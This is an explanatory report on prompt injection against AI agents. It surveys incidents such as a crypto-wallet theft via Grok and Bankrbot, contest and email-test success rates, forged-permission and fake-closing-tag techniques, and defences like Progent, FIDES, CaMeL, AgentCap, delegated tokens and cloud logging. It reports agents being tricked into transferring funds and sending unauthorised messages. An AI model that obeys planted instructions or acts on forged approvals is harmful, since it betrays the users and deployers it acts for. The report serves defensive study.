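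Cline's account names the injection flaw as the weakness but doesn't trace the intruder's steps. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), a separate analysis, attributes the theft to injected report titles and dates it to 27 January, thirteen days before Khan went public. It finds that the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration better than a malicious campaign. The program the intruder added was legitimate, and Cline found no sign of stolen user data. Khan denies testing the flaw on Cline's own repository, in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

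Other attackers have been after money. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how an attacker used a coded post on X to trick two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. This case is more like the shop's refunds than Cline's is, but the evidence is thinner, and an AI system generated the OECD's summary. In July, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The finding doesn't show how often such attempts work.

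### Training the model and marking outside text

Developers already train models to rank a deployer's instructions above a user's. They extend this training to outside text, and reward the model for finishing the user's task without obeying instructions planted in an email or web page. SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, was trained on pairs of answers, one that followed a planted instruction and one that ignored it. This training made the model more likely to ignore such instructions.

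*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures and remedies, concludes that training a model to rank instructions reduces the risk of injection but does not eliminate it. It adds that researchers have tested this training mainly on models outside deployed agents. A model that ignores an instruction in a single document may still follow one it reads halfway through a long task.

The application can also mark outside text more clearly by enclosing it in special tags or changing it throughout, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. It can then tell the model never to obey instructions in text marked this way. If an attacker can guess the closing tag, they can write a fake one and make the rest of their message look trusted. The application should choose new random tags each time or remove anything resembling a tag from the outside text.

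In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article notes that Microsoft found marking made injection harder, and that even simple tags can help. But it warns against products that claim to "stop" injection altogether, because training, marking and detection all try to impose a distinction that isn't built into the model.

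### What detectors miss

A detector is a separate program that scores outside text for signs of an injected instruction before the model reads it. Content filters work similarly but look for harmful subjects. Blocking known phrases is a weak form of detection because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two of Meta's detectors on 8,400 business emails. The emails came in pairs that differed by one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act, and in the other it made a neutral request, such as saying an automatic reply would be fine. Neither email contained the stock phrases that detectors learn to recognise.

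The researchers measured how often a detector scored a randomly chosen email with the false claim higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The older detector scored 0.43 and the newer one 0.59.

This is a hard test because recognising the claim as false requires knowing what the recipient has authorised, and the detectors didn't have that information. Someone could probably train a detector to recognise such clauses, but it would then also flag honest emails that mention a real permission. The weakness matters in practice because the EchoLeak email also got past Microsoft's detector by looking like ordinary correspondence.

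Despite its extra training, SecAlign did worse than the ordinary Llama model on the same emails when the user had asked only for a summary. The assistant should not have replied to any sender, but SecAlign replied to 88 per cent of the emails that claimed permission and 85 per cent of the neutral ones, compared with 54 and 50 per cent for the ordinary model.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave both models 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public contest. Neither model sent any emails. But when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, the ordinary model flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6 per cent. They suggest that SecAlign may have learned to suppress its response to certain patterns without getting better at judging what the user had allowed. They compared only one trained model with its original, so the results don't prove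 that such training usually backfires, but a deployer should check whether a model that ignores injections can still report them.

### Success rates when testers can adapt

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on agents running 13 models. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make a mail assistant mark as read a message about an urgent contract deadline.

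An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Participants could read each response and try again. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so participants were not running out of ideas.

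If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once within 139 tries against Claude or 8 against Gemini. The 8,648 successes make up 3.2 per cent of all attempts, but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 attempts for which participants asked for a verdict.

The contest was easier than a real attack because participants could see the agent's conversation before writing their injection. But it was also harder, because they had only one turn to mislead the agent, and an attack that did damage usually didn't count if it left a trace in the answer. Several of the companies whose models were tested sponsored the contest and employ some of the study's authors, although participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

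Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to attack an assistant running on the same model. The attacker wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a message when the user had authorised it only to read. The attacker had the assistant's system prompt and attempted each of 150 scenarios in three separate runs of up to 15 rounds. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for emails written without this process. The first email worked in 61.4 per cent of cases, so tailoring the email to the assistant contributed more than repetition did. Most of the successful emails included a forged record of the user's permission, which the assistant could not check.

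The best of these emails also worked on other companies' models without any changes, as the table shows.

| Model attacked | Attacker | Attempts allowed | Could adapt to this model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prewritten emails | 1 per scenario | No | 0.67% of scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Program | Up to 45 per scenario | Yes | 96.7% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.4 | Emails written for Sonnet 4.6 | 1 per scenario | No | 63.3% of scenarios |
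| Gemini 3 Pro | Emails written for Sonnet 4.6 | 1 per scenario | No | 92.6% of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | People | Repeated attempts | Yes | 0.5% of attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Repeated attempts | Yes | 8.5% of attempts |

The contest and the email test conflict less than their different rates imply, because they tested different kinds of action. In the email test, the assistant only had to send a message that the user hadn't asked for, and its system prompt allowed it to act in some circumstances. The actions in the contest were plainly against the user's interests, which gives a model more reason to refuse. A forged permission for a routine action, such as a small refund, is closer to the email test. Developers have released newer models since both tests, so the rates are better evidence of how much the attacker's skill matters than of how well the latest models resist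 attacks.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, which parameterised queries reliably prevent. With a parameterised query, a website sends its database the command and the visitor's text separately. The database treats the text only as a value, such as a name to search for, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

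David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. A language model has no equivalent of the separate value, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate the flaw, only to make attacks less likely or less harmful.

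Singh and colleagues nevertheless put prompt injection in the same category as SQL injection and confused-deputy attacks. The grouping makes sense as a description of the cause, because in each case a stranger's text directs a program that has more authority than the stranger. David C accepts this similarity and objects only to what developers infer from it. The article also cites the history of SQL injection as a warning. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of break-ins.

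This argument applies to models as developers build them now. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the basic flaw was that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a new design might separate them more clearly. If such a design worked, David C's objection would be much weaker.

### Claims that an agent can't check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. That statement is a factual claim, not a disguised instruction, and the agent should pay if it is true. An agent that ignored all such claims would be safe from false ones, but it would also reject genuine approvals.

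Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base this on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it is shared. They apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. An attacker can lie about any of them, for example by pretending that a request came from the user.

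Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker invented it. Since the agent receives the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, q, in both. It then makes these errors:

chance of refusing the genuine request = 1 − q

chance of obeying the false one = q

The two always add up to 1. Training can change q, but any reduction in one error increases the other by the same amount.

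Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that such a pair of situations always exists. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that an employee promised her a refund by phone. If the shop doesn't record such promises, the assistant can't tell whether she is right. If employees enter each promise in the order record, software can look it up, which resolves the dilemma for that claim. An attacker can then invent a different story, so the argument is strongest for agents that accept many kinds of request from strangers and weakest for those with a few tasks that the deployer can check against its own records.

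Their other experiments suggest that clearer instructions also help. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to contact an outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Nobody was trying to deceive the agents in this test, so such a rule may protect less well against an attacker who forges the approval.

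### When a lower success rate is enough

The fall from 65 to 34 per cent between two versions of GPT suggests that models can improve even if developers never remove the flaw. A deployer might therefore accept the risk for some tasks, as businesses accept some credit-card fraud. Neither David C's argument nor Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's rules this out. David C advises developers to reduce the risk and then ask whether they can tolerate what remains. If they can't, the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that their result doesn't make defences futile.

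Whether the risk is tolerable depends on the expected loss:

E = m × s × H

Here m is the number of injected messages a month, s is the share that succeed and H is the loss from each success. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 200 such messages a month and the shop loses 50 pounds each time one succeeds. At the contest's lowest success rate, 0.5 per cent, the shop loses 50 pounds a month, and at the highest, 8.5 per cent, it loses 850 pounds. If the assistant saves 2,000 pounds a month in wages, the savings exceed the losses at any success rate below 20 per cent.

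A mail assistant with access to confidential contracts might save its owner the same amount, but one leak could cost 500,000 pounds. With 200 injected messages a month, the assistant would be worth using only if fewer than one in 50,000 succeeded. Testing can hardly establish a rate that low, because testers would need about 150,000 independent attempts without a single success to be 95 per cent confident of it. The contest averaged about 21,000 attempts per model, so even if every attempt on a model had failed, the result would not have ruled out a rate seven times too high.

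An attacker can also make a past success rate irrelevant. A bank can predict credit-card fraud fairly well because it sees a great many cases, but one person who finds wording that reliably works on the shop's assistant can send it 200 times. If those emails succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time, as recycled emails did against GPT-5.4, the shop would lose about 6,300 pounds a month, over three times what the assistant saves. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so the attacker may not need to develop the wording against that particular shop.

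The shop can't know s in advance, but it can limit H by having ordinary software check each refund before paying it.

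## Checking an agent's actions outside the model

The software that checks a refund can be short. It receives the model's request as a tool name and a few values, such as an order number and an amount, and compares them with the shop's records. A sentence planted in an email can change what the model requests, but it doesn't affect the comparison, because the software doesn't read the email.

### The confused deputy

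The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save debugging information. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

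Surapani and colleagues argue that each time an agent calls a tool, a check has to establish both who granted the authority for the action and where the text that prompted it came from. When the shop's assistant worked through the overnight complaints, an employee had granted the authority, but a stranger's message prompted the refund. Software that checks only the employee's permissions would allow the refund, which is the same mistake the operating system made.

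Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that permits one kind of action on one particular thing. With capabilities, a user who wants debugging information has to give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file has no token for it.

### One refund, three checks

Suppose the model requests a 30-pound refund for the customer with the cracked kettle and names the card that should receive it. The refund software takes the customer number from her signed-in session and checks that the order is hers. It checks that 30 pounds is within the 50-pound limit and no more than she paid. It then checks that the card matches the one in the order's payment record, and pays the refund.

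If a courier writes a note telling the assistant to refund somebody else's order, the model may obey, but the software rejects the request because the order belongs to another customer. It also rejects a request to pay a different account because the payee doesn't match the one on record. The software has to read the payee on record from a field that only the payment system can write, since the order record also contains the courier's note. The shop can also remove the payee setting from the refund tool, so that refunds always go to the original card.

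The toaster refund passes all of these checks. An employee is signed in, so there is no customer session to compare with the order. The stranger did buy the toaster, and the money goes back to the stranger's own card. To stop the refund, the shop has to check something else, such as whether the warehouse received a return.

Hand-written checks suit a tool with few arguments. An office assistant with a mailbox and shared files is harder to check this way, because the right recipient depends on the request. Researchers have built several systems to check such agents and often test them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack (workplace chat) accounts, where an attacker has planted instructions in some of the data.

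### Progent and permission rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Ordinary code enforces the rules and blocks any call that none of them allows. In one example, a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The rules allow the agent to read 20 emails and to post to that one account. No rule allows it to send email, so it cannot carry out an instruction in one of the emails to forward the inbox.

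Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. The rules may have to change as the agent works. It might look up the user's Slack name, for instance, which allows a narrower rule, or open a to-do list that calls for another tool. The model that proposes the new rules may by then have read an injection, so Progent compares the calls that the new rules allow, A(P′), with those that the old rules allowed, A(P). If

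A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then every newly allowed call was already allowed, and Progent applies the change. Otherwise someone has to approve it. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison, so an injection that fools the model still can't widen the permissions by itself.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with GPT-4o. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten other kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

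These tests assumed a careless user who approves every change that loosens the rules. When the rules stayed as first written, attacks succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time, so most of the benefit came from the initial rules, which no attacker could have influenced. The method needs one model call to write the rules, and one or two more after each tool call to decide whether to change them.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes writing such rules by hand, and that a malicious tool result may cause an update to loosen them. The solver requests approval for any loosening, so the user is protected only if someone refuses the malicious change.

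### FIDES and the origin of data

Progent looks at what an agent is about to do. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, also tracks what influenced the decision. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces gets the stricter label. For two documents x and y,

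readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Similarly, one untrusted sentence makes the whole summary untrusted.

Two rules use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of that action. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read all of it.

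An ordinary agent under these rules could do very little after reading its first email, because everything it wrote from then on would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can call a tool to send the contents to the user's manager without seeing them itself. If the task depends on what the text says, a separate model with no tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. An attacker may still cause a false "yes", but can't use the answer to pass an instruction to the main model.

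With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With the rules switched off and only the hidden variables kept, 21 succeeded. FIDES also completed fewer tasks when it was not under attack. Averaged over the four parts of AgentDojo, the completion rate fell from 84 to 50 per cent. The largest drops were in banking, from 98.8 to 52.5 per cent, and Slack, from 93.3 to 47.6 per cent. The rules cause many of these failures by design, since several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do whatever it says. A stronger model helped with others. Under the same rules, OpenAI's o1 completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-4o.

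The zero result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses. That is a fair way to test the rules, but a deployer can't know which fields future attackers will use. If the shop labels customers' messages as untrusted but forgets couriers' notes, an attack in those notes can still trigger a refund.

### CaMeL and planning before reading

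Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published that year. It divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request, has access to the tools and writes a short program. The other reads outside text but can't call any tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The planning model writes a program with three steps: fetch the email, have the reading model extract the address, and send the reminder. An instruction in the email can't add a fourth step, because the plan was complete before the program fetched the email. But the instruction might still cause the reading model to return an attacker's address. Willison's original proposal had this weakness, and CaMeL addresses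 it by running the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule, such as that the recipient must be someone the user already trusts. If the address fails the check, the system can ask the user.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. With CaMeL's data rules on, no attack succeeded in the 231 attacked runs that finished, but CaMeL completed only 37.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 66.7 per cent with the rules off. Even with the rules off, only one attack in 240 succeeded, so planning first provided nearly all the protection in this test. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the plan for the task never includes a step that the attacker needs.

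The same researchers found ways that data could slip past CaMeL's labels. The interpreter labels a variable only when the program changes it. If a variable keeps its old value because a bank balance is high, that value reveals something about the balance but carries no label. Garby and colleagues have an interest in pointing out this flaw because they are promoting their own system, which has machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of leak. Their system completed 75 per cent of the tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in two of 432 attacked runs.

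In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models and on groups of agents that pass work to one another. Across five models, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent when every agent used CaMeL. In the attacks that still worked, one agent placed outside text in its instructions to another, which then treated the text as its user's request. A version of CaMeL that passes such text through a separate channel stopped all of these attacks.

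On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average. The researchers used no data rules, so these losses come from planning alone. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results, because the planning model writes its program before it sees any results.

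### AgentCap and permissions that expire

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses Hardy's capabilities. Under AgentCap, an agent has no standing permission to use its tools. For each call, it states a purpose from a fixed list, and a policy program decides whether to issue a signed token. The token covers one action on one resource, for one agent in one session, and a gateway checks it before the call reaches the tool. In a sample policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent can get it only if it already has a token to read the account balance.

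An injection can influence the purpose that the model states, so the policy also protects individual arguments. The deployer marks the payee argument as protected and labels the fields that strangers can write to. AgentCap then rejects a payee whose name appears only in those fields, but accepts one that the user also mentioned.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each part of AgentDojo and froze the policies before testing. Across 949 attacks, the success rate fell from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Across 1,054 attacks on InjecAgent, a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 23.2 to 8.6 per cent with GPT-4o and from 12.0 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. Every check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible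 compared with the time a model takes to answer.

The successful attacks on GPT-4o either produced only text, used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or came through a field without a label. GPT-5.4 scored zero under the same policy, with the same gaps, so its score depends partly on the model. A check outside the model is supposed to avoid that dependence.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent and cuts it by 30 per cent after every refused call. Three refusals lower the score from the default of 0.8 to 0.27, and the agent then loses all its permissions. A stranger could put the assistant out of service by sending emails that provoke three refused calls. The score recovers slowly because each normal action closes only 1 per cent of the gap between it and 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so after a single refusal the agent would need 79 normal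 actions before it could pay anyone.

### Comparing the four

The arrows in the table show the change when the defence is added, except for CaMeL, where they show the change when its data rules are switched on.

| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | Extra model calls; approval for 6% of rule changes |
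| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% | Labels on data; extra model calls to read hidden text |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 → 0 of 231 | 67% → 38% | Two models; data rules; documented tool results |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81% → 78% | Hand-written policy; under 0.2 ms a check |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points fewer | The same |

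The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers used different models and left out different attacks, and every figure except CaMeL's comes from the system's own developers. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent themselves, it let through about as many attacks as AgentCap did but completed only 68 per cent of the tasks, because the model that wrote its rules often left out legitimate values, which were then blocked. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss in task completion.

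AgentDojo is also becoming too easy. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill's test with no defence, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true attack success rate of 0.4 per cent. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed rather than adapted to each defence. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of adaptive attack on Progent, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave such tests to future work. Rewording an email doesn't get past a check that compares two account numbers, so an adaptive attacker would look for a field that nobody labelled or an argument that nobody protected.

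The loss of tasks is partly intentional. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes eleven researchers whose designs "constrain the actions of agents to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". A shop loses little from this restriction because its assistant has only a few tasks, but for a general office assistant, losing a third of its usefulness might be worse than the attacks.

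### What the checks let through

Two attacks succeeded against Garby and colleagues' system, both on a task where the user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it. The attacker has replaced the bill, so the agent does exactly what the user asked, paying the payee named in the document the user chose. Rules about where data comes from can forbid all payments based on documents, but they can't distinguish a forged bill from a real one. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they meant to prevent.

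None of the four systems checks whether an answer is true. An injected review can lead an agent to recommend a bad hotel without any forbidden tool call, and an injected email can make a summary come out blank. Attackers can also misuse permitted channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. If the sandbox permits email, an injected agent can put confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL's labels can catch this if the recipient isn't allowed to read the data, but not if an authorized recipient passes it on.

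Harm can also build up over many calls that are acceptable one at a time. An assistant allowed to refund up to 50 pounds at a time can make a hundred refunds of 49 pounds. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's rules for judging only one moment of a run and proposes checking the whole plan before it starts. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) finds that checks on single calls, including Progent's, can't express rules about a sequence. AgentCap covers part of this by requiring some permissions before others and forbidding certain combinations. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limits on accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems. For the shop, a daily cap on total refunds would prevent most of this harm, but total harm is hard to measure when the actions are emails or file changes.

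### Acting with the user's rights

All these checks are easier if the agent starts with little authority. Many deployers give an agent its own account, with access to everything that any user might need, so a customer who misleads it may reach other customers' orders. With delegated identity, the agent acts for a particular user and has at most that user's rights:

agent's rights = user's rights ∩ deployer's rules ∩ what the task needs

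The agent may do only what all three allow. When the kettle customer signs in, the shop's application can exchange her session token for a new one at a token service. The new token names her as the person and the assistant as the program acting for her. It works only at the refund service, covers only her orders and expires within minutes. If the assistant passes part of the job to another agent, that agent gets an even narrower token.

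Dantuluri and Sundi simulated this with 2,000 random delegations in an environment of 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 of them on average with narrowed tokens, and all 8,100 with a broad token passed down unchanged, because they assumed the broad token allows every action. The more useful result is that narrowed tokens limited a hijacked agent's reach to the size of its task, however many systems the company might add.

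Delegation helps less when the user has broad rights. The employee who handled the overnight complaints is allowed to refund any order, so an assistant that inherits those rights is too. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that narrows the rights further for each request. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the gateway hides the tool for exporting records, even though the user has the right to export them. If a user asks to find duplicates and delete one, the gateway treats finding and deleting as separate permissions and grants the permission to delete only after the user has chosen a record.

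In 306 trials, the combined system never carried out an unsafe action, but it accepted unsafe actions as drafts for later review at rates between 9 and 27 per cent because the software that interpreted the request had allowed too much. A stricter version stopped this but completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

### Tokens stolen from an AI chat product

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat product that answers visitors on customers' websites. Many customers connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales and support records, and Drift held access tokens for those accounts. Google's threat researchers reported that in August 2025 intruders used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys.

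The intruders did not need to mislead the chat model. They sent their own requests to Salesforce with valid tokens, and Salesforce returned the data those tokens allowed. Action checks inside Drift would not have stopped these requests either.

The tokens gave Drift a form of delegated access, since each customer had granted it, but they allowed much more than a chat with a website visitor requires. An attacker could not have exported records with a token that could only add a new contact. Binding the tokens to Drift's own servers would have prevented anyone from using stolen copies elsewhere.

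### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly reach their tools through MCP, whose authorisation rules build on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user signs in and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The agent's software then receives a token and presents it to the tool server, which checks it. Dantuluri and Sundi reviewed the revision of 28 July 2026 and credit it with short-lived tokens and checks outside the model. Each token also names the server it is for, so a thief can't use it on a different server.

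They found nothing in it that makes an agent narrow its authority when it delegates to another agent, and no record of which agent passed authority to which. Scopes also describe only what a program may ever do, so a token with permission to send payments works whether the payee came from the user or from a stranger's email. Zhu and Wang noticed this gap in the June 2025 revision, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao noticed it in the November 2025 revision.

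MCP leaves such decisions to whoever builds the server or puts a gateway in front of it, and developers can't rely on their other tools to make them. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose employer sells a product that authorises agents' calls, found no built-in authorisation in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents. By default, all three carry out whatever calls the model requests.

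### When a person has to approve

With human approval, an agent can complete many of the tasks that strict rules would block. For example, the rules might block paying a bill from a document, but a person could approve the payment because they may know that the landlord's account number hasn't changed. Garby and colleagues cite another research team whose agent completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its data rules and 8 with them. That team suggested asking the user to confirm actions that no secure rule would allow.

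In Progent's tests, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo was zero when a human reviewed rule changes and 1.0 per cent when the system approved them all. The researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to an unlimited set of recipients, so the result shows what careful review can achieve rather than what ordinary users do. Such care is more plausible because only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval.

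People approve too readily when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless, because they learn to stop reading them. Willison worries about any design that needs users to think about security rules. He points out that even experts slip, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Attackers can also exploit the habit by flooding a reviewer with plausible requests, so Zhu and Wang limit how many drafts an agent can create. An agent may also do more than the reviewer approved, so their gateway ties each approval to the exact action and rejects any later change.

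The shop can keep human approvals rare by letting software decide every case that the shop's records can settle. If the assistant handles 300 refunds a day and an employee spends 20 seconds on each, the job takes 100 minutes and she soon starts approving them out of habit. If she sees only the dozen refunds with no record of a return or damage, she can spend two minutes on each and still finish in under half an hour. The approval screen should take the payee, amount and order from the tool call, because a stranger who misled the model may also have influenced any explanation it writes.

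## What monitoring reveals about a subverted service

A thief who calls the provider directly with the shop's key bypasses the refund software and its approval screen, while the stranger with the toaster used that software and passed every check. In both cases, the shop can find out what happened only from its records, and which records it has depends largely on settings someone chose long before the attack.

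### Four records of one request

The account activity log lists the calls that people and programs make to the provider's systems. Each entry gives the identity used for the call, the time, the network address and whether the call succeeded. Amazon's version, CloudTrail, records calls to Bedrock's models by default, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Calls to agents built on Bedrock are in a separate category, which CloudTrail records only if the customer switches it on. The log can show that the shop's assistant called a model at 09:14, but not what the question was about.

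The usage record counts calls and tokens, which determine the bill. AWS describes dashboards that show these counts for one model in one account or for every model across many accounts. A graph of a day's traffic makes a spike easy to notice, but it doesn't show whether an attacker or a customer used the tokens.

The text of requests and answers is the record most likely to show that someone is using the shop's assistant to write fraudulent letters, but Bedrock doesn't keep it for the customer by default. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, customers configure this logging separately for each region (a group of Amazon's data centres) and can send the logs only to storage in the same account and region.

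Tool actions are the things an agent did, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. The shop's refund software can record these actions itself. Deployers that route tool calls through Amazon's agent gateway have to turn on logging and pay extra for it, as AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* explains. Amazon removes the contents of requests and responses from this log, according to AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*. The log can therefore show that the assistant called the refund tool, but the shop needs its refund software's record to learn who got the money.

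| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | How late it arrives | On by default at Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account activity | Identity, time, address and type of call | The provider creates it and the deployer can read it | Usually minutes | Yes, for direct calls to models |
| Usage and billing | Calls, tokens and cost for each model | Both | Minutes for counts, often hours for charges | Yes |
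| Text | Subject, language and instructions | The deployer, if it switches logging on; some providers keep their own copy | Soon after each answer | No |
| Tool actions | What the agent read, changed or paid | Mostly the deployer | At once in the deployer's own software | No, for the agent gateway |

Other providers have different defaults. A company that runs its own model has to create all four records itself, and it may have none if it never set up logging.

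### Signs that come before heavy use

Thieves usually test a stolen key before they use or sell it. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, Datadog Security Labs, 6 October 2026) examines two programs that do this testing. McCloskey found them on VirusTotal, where people submit suspicious files. Both programs work through lists of stolen Amazon credentials, identify the account behind each one, test Bedrock in several regions and save the credentials that work.

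McCloskey analyzes one of the programs. The program confirms that the credential is valid, then requests a list of available models from each region. It sends a one-word message, by default to one of the cheaper models, and limits the answer to four tokens. Any reply counts as success. The program can then look up the account's remaining promotional credits, which helps its user estimate what the credential is worth.

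Such a test costs too little to trigger a spending alert, but it leaves a pattern in the activity log that is odd for a support assistant. An application that has used the same model for a year has no reason to list models in several regions or look up billing credits. McCloskey advises defenders to monitor both of Bedrock's main ways of calling a model, because these programs use one method, while two credential-harvesting platforms that Datadog studied earlier used the other.

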